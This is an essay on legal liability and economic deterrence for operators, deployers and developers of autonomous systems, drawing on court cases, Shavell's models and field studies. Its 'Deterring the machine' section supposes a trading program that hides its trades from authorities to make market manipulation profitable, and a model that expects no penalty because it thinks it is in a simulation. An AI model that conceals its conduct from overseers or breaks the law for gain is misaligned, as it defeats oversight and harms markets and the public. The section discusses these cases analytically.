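A provider or deployer that breaks these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, generally whichever is higher. The Act doesn't make the individual overseer pay, and it gives an injured person no claim for damages, though it could indirectly affect a claim under other laws. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A court might therefore presume that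 a high-risk system with no workable way to stop it is defective. A claim against a deployer that gives the overseer too little time would instead fall under national negligence law.

### Users of software agents

Most software agents that write code or make purchases are not high-risk under the AI Act, so general law determines who is liable for them. If a user tells an agent to free up disk space and it deletes his family photographs while he is away, the new Product Liability Directive may help him, because it covers the destruction of data that isn't for professional use. He would still have to show that the agent was defective, and a court could reduce his compensation if he had carelessly given it access to everything. If the agent deletes a client's files, the client will probably sue the user for negligence or breach of contract. The user could then try to recover his loss from the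 developer, whose terms of service may limit what it owes.

In the United States, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind the agent's user even if nobody reviewed what the agent did. Most states have adopted this rule through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which dates from 1999. In California, since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they weren't careless, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

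Decided cases about agents are still rare, but courts have dealt with simpler systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The airline was the deployer and could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own website.

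In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by those cases. This was an easy case because the lawyers had a clear professional duty to check the output and, unlike a safety driver, had as much time as they needed to do so.

Deciding what a user "knew" is harder when software acted without him. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure, and the trading platform reversed the trades. The platform argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake that the other side must have known about. Singapore's highest court looked at what the other side's programmer had known and believed, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. He had set an extreme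 default price in case market data failed, but hadn't known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so the platform lost. The programs in this case were deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same input in the same way. If an agent works out its own prices, its programmers may have had no beliefs about them for a court to examine.

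## The economic theory of deterring operators

Courts decide who must pay after a harm, while economists have mostly asked whether the prospect of paying makes people more careful beforehand. They call it deterrence when people's expectation of a sanction prevents harm. Deterrence can work whether or not anyone deserves the sanction.

### When care is worth its cost

Much of the standard model comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell writes x for what a person spends on care, in money or effort, p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as she spends more, and h for the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost,

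x + p(x)h.

A person who always pays for the full harm faces this same total herself, so she has a reason to take as much care as is worth taking and no more.

Operators rarely face the full total. A court may never hold them liable, the case may take years, and they may not have the money. For a single precaution, such as paying attention, a person who cares only about her own costs will take it if

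cost of care < fall in accident probability × expected sanction.

An operator's expected sanction is what she would lose if a court held her liable, multiplied by the chance of being held liable and reduced for the delay. Her loss can't be more than she owns.

Suppose that paying attention costs an operator $2,000 a year. She doesn't hand this money to anyone. It is what someone would have to pay her to put her phone away and stay alert through many dull hours. Her attention cuts the yearly risk of a $10 million harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so it prevents an average of

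(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $10 million = $5,000

of harm a year. That is a good bargain for society.

It is a terrible bargain for the operator. She owns $100,000, has a 50% chance of escaping liability, and would pay five years after the accident. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, losing a dollar in five years matters as much to her as losing 62 cents today. Her expected sanction after an accident is therefore

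$100,000 × 0.5 × 0.62 ≈ $31,000,

and attention reduces her yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 2,000. She would give up $2,000 to save about $16.

| Who pays | Amount at stake | Yearly saving from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with $100,000 | $100,000 | $16 |
| Company that can pay in full | $10 million | $1,550 |
| Same company, damages doubled | $20 million | $3,100 |
| Someone who always pays in full, at once | $10 million | $5,000 |

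The Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict, so the five-year delay is not pessimistic. But the operator's limited assets weaken deterrence far more than delay or the chance of escaping liability. Even if she were certain to pay at once, attention would still save her only $50.

A company that could pay the full $10 million would save about $1,550, still less than the $2,000 cost of attention. Courts can raise damages to correct for the chance that an injurer escapes paying. Shavell's rule is that if injurers pay with probability q, damages should be h/q, which here means doubling them. The company's saving then rises to $3,100, which is more than attention costs. Adding interest from the date of the accident would also offset the delay and raise the saving to the full $5,000. The $243 million that the Benavides jury ordered Tesla to pay was about 1.9 times the plaintiffs'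 losses. By Shavell's rule, that would be the right amount if companies in Tesla's position paid for about 53% of such accidents, though the jury was punishing Tesla, not applying the rule.

Doubling damages would not deter the operator any further, because the operator would lose the same $100,000 either way. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that economists had long treated escaping liability and being unable to pay as one problem, and propose to separate them. The example supports separating them, because higher damages help when operators might escape liability but not when they are unable to pay.

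Courts can imprison people regardless of what they own, but with the same odds and delay, a prison term would have to feel as bad as losing about $12.9 million to make staying attentive worthwhile for the operator. Even if conviction were certain and immediate, it would have to feel as bad as losing $4 million. Several years in prison might feel that bad to some people, but Vasquez and Riad both got probation.

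If attention can't change the risk, no sanction can make it worthwhile, because attention doesn't lower the operator's expected sanction. Mara is in this position when the technician has left her stop button disconnected. Complacency has a similar effect. An operator who believes the machine fails a tenth as often as it really does will think that attention saves her only $1.60, although its value to everyone else hasn't changed.

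The model leaves out conscience and fear. If causing a death would distress the operator as much as losing $4 million, she would stay attentive without any threat from the law. A driver also has her own life to protect. The $16 measures only what liability adds to these motives.

### The judgment-proof problem

People who can't pay for the harm they cause are "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If injurers must pay regardless of fault, those with few enough assets take no care at all, and the rest take more care the more they own. Judgment-proof injurers also take part in too many risky activities. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric company worth $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can't lose more than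 it has.

The problem is less severe when people are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, care only reduces the chance of having to pay, whereas under a negligence rule, someone who takes proper care pays nothing even if an accident happens. In the example, a careless company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, and a careful one has no liability. Attention therefore saves the company about $3,100 a year in expected liability, instead of $1,550 under strict liability, which is enough to justify paying for attention without any increase in damages. The operator's saving also doubles, but only to $31.

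This advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Half the accidents that happen to an inattentive operator would have happened even if she had been paying attention. If courts excuse her for those, as the but-for test requires, the savings drop back to $16 for her and $1,550 for the company. Shavell's survey discusses both approaches and mostly assumes that courts don't excuse such accidents, since they often lack the information to tell which accidents proper care would have prevented.

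Courts also have trouble observing care. Shavell notes that a driver can control her general habit of attention but not every momentary lapse, while a court usually sees only the lapse. In his model, people who can pay damages therefore take more care than is worthwhile, and courts still find some of them negligent. This is a serious problem for supervisors, because experiments suggest that even conscientious people lose concentration when a machine nearly always works.

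Judgment-proof people have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of her premium pays for losses she would never have borne. A law could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer could observe the operator's attention, a fair premium for full cover would be about $3,100 a year for an inattentive operator and $1,550 for an attentive one, which would give her the same incentive as the company that can pay in full. If the insurer couldn't observe it, she would pay the same premium either way, and compulsory insurance would remove even her $16 incentive to be careful. A camera that records where an operator is looking could therefore make insurance much more useful, if insurers are allowed to see the recordings and do check them.

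Another option is to let only people with enough assets do the work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules may exclude people who ought to take part. Almost nobody who could pay $10 million wants a job monitoring robots, so requiring operators to have that much would exclude nearly everyone willing to do the work.

A government could also charge for the risk before any harm occurs. Shavell's example is a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in pollution damage. The firm could not pay for all the damage, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, which is the expected harm. A warehouse company could similarly pay a fee that rises with the number of robots each supervisor watches. Setting the fee would require an estimate of how much each extra robot adds to the risk, which is hard to make when serious accidents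 are rare.

### The case for holding operators liable

If the threat of liability persuades enough operators like Mara to refuse an unsafe role, the deployer must make the role safer or pay more to fill it. By paying higher wages, the deployer would bear part of the cost of the risk even if nobody ever sued it.

Sanctions on operators are hard to rely on for deterring large, rare harms. An operator who faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of such a harm, and an expected sanction of $31,000 if it occurs, has an expected loss of about $31 a year, which is too little to make her turn down the job. If she also feared a criminal sentence that felt like losing $2 million, she might want about $620 more a year. But a deployer that cuts the number of operators from two to one may save $50,000 a year, so it could pay her the extra $620 and keep the unsafe arrangement.

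The argument is stronger for smaller, more frequent harms. With the same chance of escape and the same delay, a 1 in 20 yearly risk of a $50,000 harm puts about $780 a year at stake, although the harm is 200 times smaller. An operator might well refuse a badly designed role over that amount, or ask for better equipment, but only if she knows the risk and is free to say no. A worker whose employer has told her that the robots are safe won't ask for extra pay, and one who badly needs the job may accept it anyway.

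Liability can also give operators a reason to act on what only they know. Mara knows whether she slept last night, whether she has stopped checking screen nine, and how many near-collisions nobody recorded. An inspector who visits twice a year can't write rules about these things. Shavell makes a related point about how often a driver checks her mirror. Courts can't easily observe this, so a negligence rule won't affect it much. But a driver who pays for every accident she causes has a reason to check, even if no one could prove that she didn't.

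This is probably the best economic argument for holding operators liable, but it has drawbacks. Strict liability influences hidden behaviour most effectively, yet it would also make Mara pay for accidents she could not have prevented. Liability may also discourage her from sharing what she knows. If she reports two near-collisions and a robot later injures someone, her report is evidence that she knew of the danger. A law that kept such reports out of lawsuits against the people who wrote them would reduce this problem.

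### Employers' liability

Shavell's two main reasons for vicarious liability are that employers usually have more money than operators and often know more about the danger. An employer who must pay for an employee's accidents can train her, stop her from doing a dangerous task, or change her equipment. Shavell's example is a company that buys a double-walled tanker to carry hazardous waste. The warehouse company could give Mara four screens, buy robots that brake sooner, or keep people out of the aisles while robots are moving.

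If operators and employers could both always pay damages, it might matter little which of them the law made liable, since they could shift the cost between them through wages. But operators can't pay, so employers have to find another way to make them careful. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, Shavell (1997) observes that the worst an employer can usually do to a careless employee is dismiss him. He gives the example of a nuclear power plant operator who could earn $50,000 elsewhere and whose error could cause hundreds of millions of dollars in injuries. The company might pay the operator $70,000, so that he has more to lose if dismissed, as long as his extra care reduces its expected liability by more than $20,000.

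Companies may still pay operators too little from society's point of view. The extra $20,000 is an expense for the company but only a transfer for society, so it might be best to pay the plant operator $120,000. But higher wages also raise the price of electricity and discourage people from buying it. Shavell finds that the best level of damages can be above or below the harm because these effects oppose each other, and he advises caution in applying the result.

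Paying operators more has little effect when accidents are very rare. In the earlier example, the fear of losing the job after an accident would justify $2,000 worth of attention only if the job were worth $4 million more to the operator than her next-best option. But Shavell's model assumes that employers can't observe how careful their employees are. If a manager checks recordings and dismisses people for inattention, the operator risks her job whether or not an accident happens. If losing the job would cost her $20,000, a 1 in 10 chance each year of being caught would be enough to justify the effort.

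The company would probably also have to pay the operator about $2,000 more a year for doing a harder job. If courts double damages, the company saves $3,100 in expected liability, which leaves about $1,100 per operator to spend on checking after the raise. Uber already had the cameras, so frequent checks would have been fairly cheap. It also had enough money to pay damages for an accident. Vicarious liability isn't always enough to make a company check, although we can't tell from a single case how much it helps.

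Vicarious liability has other limits. A deployer may be a small company with few assets, or may keep its robots in a subsidiary that owns little else. Courts sometimes make shareholders or a parent company pay for a subsidiary's harm, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but a deployer may hope to avoid this. Employers are also generally not vicariously liable for independent contractors, so a company might hire its supervisors as contractors. Someone using a software agent at home has no employer who could be held liable for that use.

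### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* helped found the economic study of liability, suggested looking for the party who could avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Making this "cheapest cost avoider" pay for accidents gives the party best placed to prevent them a reason to do so.

Suppose the developer of Mara's robots could retrain their vision software on images of kneeling people for $500,000. If 1,000 operators supervise these robots and the improvement lasts five years, retraining costs $100 per operator per year. If it halves the risk, it achieves as much as an operator's attention at a twentieth of the price. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider, even though Mara was the last person who could have stopped the robot.

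Shavell points out that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. It is often worth having both take care. After the retraining, the yearly risk is 1 in 2,000 without Mara's attention and 1 in 4,000 with it. Her attention now prevents $2,500 of harm a year on average, so it is still worth its $2,000 cost. If the retraining had instead cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, and attention still halved it, her attention would prevent only $500 of harm, and society would do better to let her do something else. A rule that always requires close supervision can become wasteful as machines improve.

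When several parties should take care, dividing the damages between them can weaken everyone's incentives. In our example, a company that expects to pay a third of the damages (roughly Tesla's share in the Benavides case) however careful it is would save only about $520 a year from attention, compared with $1,550 if it paid them all. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can avoid this. If everyone else is taking proper care, a single careless party pays for the entire harm, so each has a full incentive to be careful. The rule requires courts to know what proper care is for each party, and nobody has settled that yet for the developers of learning systems.

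### Liability rules for automated machines

Economists have begun to adapt these models to machines that make decisions. *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) considers a future in which every car drives itself and passengers have no control. Driver negligence then becomes irrelevant, and many legal scholars have recommended making manufacturers strictly liable. Shavell argues that, in his model, accident risks would be about the same under this rule as with no liability.

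A collision between two cars that costs each owner $25,000, or $50,000 in total, illustrates Shavell's reasoning. Without liability, each owner bears her own $25,000 loss. Under strict manufacturer liability, each manufacturer pays the other car's owner $25,000 and recovers the cost from its customers through a per-mile fee. Each owner is compensated for her loss but pays $25,000 per accident in fees, so an accident still costs her half of what it costs society. She will drive too much and spend too little on a safer car. Shavell would have manufacturers pay damages to the state instead, so that each owner bears both her own loss and the fee, a total of $50,000.

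The result holds only if both parties own similar machines. When a car hits a pedestrian or a robot hits a warehouse worker, the victim isn't paying a manufacturer's fees. Strict liability then makes the manufacturer bear the victim's whole loss, so the usual argument for it still applies. Paying damages to the state would also leave victims to rely on their own insurance.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, object that victims who receive nothing have little reason to sue. They propose "manufacturer residual liability" for robots that still have a human operator. Under this rule, an operator pays if her negligence, such as ignoring the robot's alerts or skipping maintenance, was the main cause of the harm. A negligent victim bears his own loss. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

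Under the proposal, operators take proper care because doing so frees them from liability. Manufacturers then expect to pay for all the remaining accidents, so they invest in safety until another dollar of research would prevent less than a dollar of harm. The expected payments become part of the robot's price, which makes dangerous robots more expensive. This works even if buyers can't judge a robot's safety. However, careful operators pay for no accidents, so they may use their robots too much. Guerra and her co-authors suggest that manufacturers charge for use, much as manufacturers in Shavell's proposal would charge by the mile.

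All of this depends on the first step, which the judgment-proof problem undermines. The operator in our example would save at most $31 by spending $2,000 on attention, so liability won't make her attentive. In the formal model, the manufacturer pays nothing when the operator is negligent, so a victim with a $10 million loss could collect $100,000 from her and nothing from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then have no reason to make the robot safer. Holding it liable for whatever the operator can't pay would fix much of this. The EU's new product liability rules already come close to imposing this liability when the robot is defective.

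Guerra and colleagues see an advantage in manufacturers building robots that record evidence of operators' negligence. Such records could show that an operator was watching television, but they could also help a manufacturer blame an operator for ignoring an alert that came too late to be useful. The proposal could prevent moral crumple zones or create them, depending largely on whether courts ask how much time the operator had to respond.

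Later work has done more to extend the proposal than to test it. *Robotic Torts* (Guerra, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) restates it as part of a unified analysis, and Parisi's *Liability or no liability* considers shifting losses to other third parties in the same way.

### Liability compared with regulation

A regulator can require a precaution and punish people for omitting it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between this approach and liability:

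- *Knowledge.* Liability works better when the people doing the risky work know more about it than the authorities do. Mara knows how tired she is, and the developer knows how often its software fails. A regulator may know neither and could easily set the wrong limit on screens.
- *Ability to pay.* Regulation works better when people couldn't pay for the harm they might do, which is true of almost every operator.
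- *The chance of a lawsuit.* Regulation also works better when injurers are likely to escape being sued, for instance because victims can't tell which software agent damaged their data.
- *Administrative costs.* Courts get involved only after a harm, while inspectors have to visit everyone.

Liability takes less enforcement than inspection because courts act only after harm occurs. If each operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm in a year, a regulator would have to inspect 1,000 operators for every case a court would hear. Shavell (2012) develops this comparison in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. But if only one careless operator in a thousand is ever sanctioned, the sanction must be enormous to deter the others, and operators can't pay that much. The saving is therefore much more useful for controlling large companies than for controlling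 their employees.

Another weakness of regulation is that it usually covers how people do something, not how much they do it. A warehouse that obeys a limit of four screens per supervisor can still hire more supervisors and run twice as many robots. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. For autonomous systems, a sensible combination might be rules on what inspectors can easily check, such as working stop buttons, screen limits and records of attention, with liability on developers and deployers for the rest.

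### Deterring the machine

If operators are too poor to deter and companies hard to reach, perhaps the threat should apply to the machine. In 2015 the Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper, which two artists had given $100 a week in bitcoin to spend on an online market. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the case to introduce "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable human is criminally to blame.

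Abbott and Sarch oppose punishing machines because it could confuse people about what punishment is, hurt innocent people connected with the machines, and encourage claims that machines deserve rights. They do think the law could coherently punish a machine, as it already punishes companies, and that doing so might deter others and express society's condemnation. But they prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to humans, and possibly wider civil liability.

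In *'Hard AI crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) want to stop asking whom to blame. They argue that focusing on blame forces lawmakers either to punish someone who isn't culpable or to rely on civil and administrative sanctions, which may be smaller than the profit from the crime. Their example is a trading program that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. Economists have long described people as *homo economicus*, who weighs costs and benefits. Nerantzi and Sartor think we can build a *machina economica* that actually does this, and deter it by making it count criminal sanctions as costs.

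In a simple version, the program estimates that manipulating the market would make $1 million, with a 20% chance that the authorities would notice. If it counts the penalty as $6 million, the expected penalty is $1.2 million, so it doesn't manipulate the market. The proposal therefore avoids the problems that make operators hard to deter. The program's assets don't limit the penalty, because nobody has to collect it, and delay doesn't weaken the penalty if the designer sets the program not to discount the future.

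But a program that multiplies the penalty by the chance of detection can also raise its expected profit by hiding its trades. If it hides them well enough to reduce that chance to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $600,000 and manipulation becomes profitable again. The designer could make it count the full $6 million whenever it classifies its conduct as illegal. That would be safer, but the program would still break the law for a profit of $7 million. An outright prohibition would be better for the worst harms.

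The machine also has to recognise that it is doing something wrong. No penalty for injuring people would have stopped Mara's robot, because its software had classified the man as packaging. A model that believes it is in a simulation, as Anthropic's models were told they were, may expect no penalty. Many current systems also don't calculate gains and losses in a form that a designer can easily edit. Training shapes their behaviour, and a penalty written into their instructions may not have the intended effect.

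Even when the proposal works, it works mostly because the developer chose what the machine is built to avoid. "Safety engineering" may be a clearer name for this than "deterrence". Developers must still be made to do it, which raises all the earlier questions about assets, escape and delay. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, limit their approach to hard AI crimes and say that easier cases leave no gap in culpability.

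*AI Crime*, a current project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, deals with developers' incentives more directly. It would build a "deterrence formula" into software agents, but punish only humans who fail to include one or who carelessly delegate tasks to an agent. Prosecutors could then check for compliance before an agent does any damage. A user could be at fault for the permissions he gave an agent, even if he was away when it deleted his files.

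## Field studies of whether liability reduces harm

Researchers can use economic models to work out when the threat of liability should make people more careful, but they need field data to find out whether it does. They look for natural experiments, in which a change in the law affects some people but not others like them, and compare accidents in the two groups. No published study seems to have done this for operators of autonomous systems, so the best evidence comes from studies of drivers, doctors and oil companies.

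### No-fault car insurance

By 1975, sixteen American states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Under these laws, a driver's own insurer pays for her injuries no matter who caused the crash. She can sue the other driver only if the harm is serious enough, so careless drivers have less to fear from lawsuits.

Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1970 to 1998 to test whether no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits over accidents, led to more deaths. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the comparison group was states that had compulsory insurance but kept ordinary lawsuits. They found that no-fault raised road deaths by about 6%. Across the whole country, that would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year.

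The main reason to doubt this result is that states choose their own laws, and those that chose no-fault may have been changing in other ways. Cohen and Dehejia found that earlier changes in road deaths didn't predict which states would adopt no-fault, which is some evidence against this concern. But when they looked only at a four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because they had much less data.

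It is also odd that the effect appears in deaths, because every no-fault state still allowed lawsuits over serious enough injuries, and a death would normally qualify. Perhaps drivers who had less to fear from minor crashes became more careless in general, which caused some fatal crashes.

Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other teams found no significant effect, and a third found an increase. In a 2015 review in the online law journal Jotwell, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom wrote that nearly a dozen attempts to measure the effect had produced mixed evidence. Some of the studies that found a marked increase examined Quebec and New Zealand, where no-fault laws went further than in the United States.

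Insurance may also make drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that when compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by one percentage point, deaths rose by about 2%. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, similarly found more deaths where states raised the minimum amount of cover. Both results fit economists' prediction that insured people take less care when insurers can't observe how careful they are.

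These studies are relevant to anyone who supervises an automated car from the driver's seat, but the people studied were driving the cars themselves. They could respond to the threat of liability by slowing down, leaving more space or staying at home. A supervisor whose mind wanders after an hour of watching a machine has fewer ways to respond.

### Medical malpractice

Like Mara, doctors can hurt someone else when they make a mistake. Since the 1970s, many American states have made malpractice lawsuits less threatening, usually by capping what patients can win for pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors careful, patients should suffer more avoidable harm after a cap.

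Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, tested this with records of births between 1989 and 2001. States changed their laws at different times, so they compared each state's births before and after its change with births elsewhere. Caps on damages raised preventable complications of labour and delivery by 6%, but had no effect on complications that a doctor can't prevent during delivery, such as a breech baby. This makes it more likely that doctors' behaviour had changed. However, the babies were no less healthy by the usual score at birth.

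A different reform reduced preventable complications by 13%. Under the traditional rule, a patient could collect all her damages from any one person or institution at fault, often the hospital. Some states ended this for defendants who bore less than half of the fault. Currie and MacLeod think this made doctors more careful because it tied each doctor's liability more closely to her own conduct. The main threat to these estimates is that states often passed several reforms together. The estimated effect of caps changed considerably when Currie and MacLeod left the other reforms out of the analysis.

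Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no sign that caps made care worse. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and again compared states that changed their laws with states that didn't. They also studied states that switched from judging doctors by local customs to judging them by a national standard. In states with poor care, this switch led courts to expect better care.

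| Measure of poor care | Change after a cap | Change after the legal standard rose |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | 0.8% more | 7.6% fewer |
| Hospital stays that better outpatient care could have avoided | 0.3% more | 47.4% fewer |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | 2.2% fewer | 12.6% fewer |
| Preventable complications of delivery | 1.2% fewer | 40.3% fewer |

None of the changes after a cap on damages was statistically significant. In states where care was already better than average, the switch to a national standard arguably lowered what courts expected, but care didn't clearly get worse.

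Some of the improvements in the right-hand column seem too large for a legal standard alone to have produced. Only about fifteen states changed the rule during the period, and those with poor care may have been catching up anyway. Frakes and Jena checked for this and found that the states didn't start to improve relative to others until the law changed. They suggest that doctors may have responded to information about what good care was, as well as to fear of lawsuits.

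Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps on damages made hospitals less safe. They studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, including Florida and Texas. An early version of the paper compared these states with 26 that had no caps in those years, and reported 10% to 15% more avoidable injuries. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not visibly rise. The injury counts came from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black also accept that some other change in health care could have caused the increase.

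These studies conflict less than they seem to. Frakes and Jena could not rule out a rise of up to 6.9% in preventable delivery complications after a cap on damages, so their result is consistent with the 6% rise that Currie and MacLeod found. It is harder to reconcile with the 10% to 15% rise that Zabinski and Black found, although they counted a wider range of injuries.

The wider literature suggests that caps on damages usually do little harm to patients. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review written with funding from a hospital association, covers more than a hundred pieces of evidence. Most studies of caps found no detectable effect on patients' outcomes, though a few found more injuries or deaths. The review also covers the most extreme case, American military doctors whose active-duty patients can't sue them at all. Jonathan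 Gruber and Michael Frakes found that these doctors ordered fewer tests, but found no detectable effect on birth outcomes.

However, caps are a weak test of deterrence, because insurers usually pay the damages, and a doctor's premium usually depends on her specialty and where she works, not on her own record. Engstrom adds that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue. A doctor mainly has to fear the stress, lost time and damage to her reputation, and a cap removes little of this. Operators have much less protection. Vasquez and Riad faced criminal charges, and no insurer could have taken the punishment for them.

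The result about legal standards may be more useful for autonomous systems. If a rule said that one person may watch no more than four robots at a time, a warehouse company would know what to do, whereas a rule that makes Mara pay for injuries leaves her to work out how to prevent them. But doctors had considerable control over the care they gave, and a higher standard for Mara would achieve little if her employer kept giving her twelve screens.

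### Drilling bonds in Texas

An oil or gas well left unplugged after it stops producing can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Small drillers used to pose a classic judgment-proof problem because they could take the profits while a well produced, then go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up.

In 2001 Texas passed a law that required drillers to post a bond. Until then, many had been able to pay the state a small annual fee instead. A driller with a bond pays an insurer a yearly premium, and if the driller abandons its wells, the insurer pays the state up to the amount of the bond. A company with up to ten wells needed a bond of $25,000, one with 11 to 99 wells needed $50,000, and a larger one needed $250,000. According to the American Economic Association, premiums depended on a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and its history of safe operation, so a poor company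 with a bad record had to pay more and might not get a bond at all.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this law to measure how much bankruptcy protection had affected the industry. Companies had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, which happened in different months, so he could check whether companies left the industry when the rule began to apply to them. He also compared small drillers with large ones, which had enough assets to pay for most damage and so had less reason to change.

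About 6% of producers left as soon as the requirement applied to them, according to an earlier version of the paper. These producers were mostly small and were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among small companies as a group, environmental outcomes improved substantially, with fewer abandoned wells and fewer violations of water protection rules.

The small companies also produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so Texas didn't lose much oil. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that production may have done more harm than it was worth. Both the cleaner records and the lower output fit Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem.

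The main threat is that something else, such as a change in the price of oil, may have affected small drillers around the same time. The staggered renewals make this unlikely to explain why companies left, but it is harder to rule out for the environmental results, which depend more on comparing small drillers with large ones. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from drillers becoming more careful and how much from the worst ones leaving. This hardly matters to the people who drink the water, but if most of the benefit came from companies leaving, a similar rule for autonomous systems would work mainly by keeping the riskiest deployers out.

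The bonds were small for a policy with such effects. A company with 99 wells needed a $50,000 bond, or about $505 per well. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The bond may have mattered more as a test than as a source of money, because a company had to persuade an insurer that it was a reasonable risk.

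The bond requirement has not secured enough money to clean up Texas's wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that the state holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of the $37.9 billion that plugging and cleaning up its wells could cost. In 2025 legislators passed a bill that requires companies to plug wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years, which regulators must start enforcing in September 2027, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Companies may also be able to avoid the cost by selling old wells to firms that are less likely to plug them. Boomhower and two colleagues have been studying how such sales affect production and clean-up.

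This is the best field evidence that the judgment-proof problem is real and that a government can reduce it before the damage happens. It applies more easily to deployers than to operators. If the warehouse company needed a bond for every robot, an insurer would have good reason to ask how many screens each supervisor watches and whether the stop buttons work. The insurer would ask the same questions if Mara had to buy the bond herself, but only the company could change the number of screens or fix the buttons.

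A lapse of attention is also harder to detect than an unplugged well. The well stays unplugged for years, so an inspector can find it, but the lapse lasts a few seconds and leaves no trace unless a camera records it.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

A driller pays for its bond every year, whether or not anything goes wrong, while a lawsuit is unlikely and far off. This difference may matter, because research on crime suggests that people respond differently to a change in the chance of a penalty than to a change in its size. The simple economic model treats the two as equivalent, since doubling either one has the same effect on the expected sanction.

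The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more effectively than the severity of the punishment, and he found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. He noted that the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of being caught, and doesn't show that people respond much to the chance of conviction or prison once caught.

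David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida, who face much harsher sentences from the day they turn 18. If the harsher sentences deterred them, their offending should have dropped sharply on that birthday, but it barely fell. The comparison is clean because people are otherwise much the same a week before and a week after they turn 18. However, teenagers who commit crimes may think less about the future than a professional operator with a career to lose.

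Drunk driving is a closer comparison. In 1967 Britain introduced roadside breath tests and a legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries fell sharply at first, especially on weekend nights, when people drink most. The effect then faded, apparently because drivers learned that the police were unlikely to test them. Uber's operators could similarly have learned that the company was unlikely to check the footage from the camera in the car.

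These findings apply to operators when inattention is a choice, such as streaming a television programme or picking up a phone. An operator whose thoughts drift while her eyes are on the road hasn't decided to take a risk, so a higher chance of being caught may do little to prevent this. For chosen inattention, Nagin's review supports the implication of the economic model that frequent checks with small penalties should work better than a rare prosecution.

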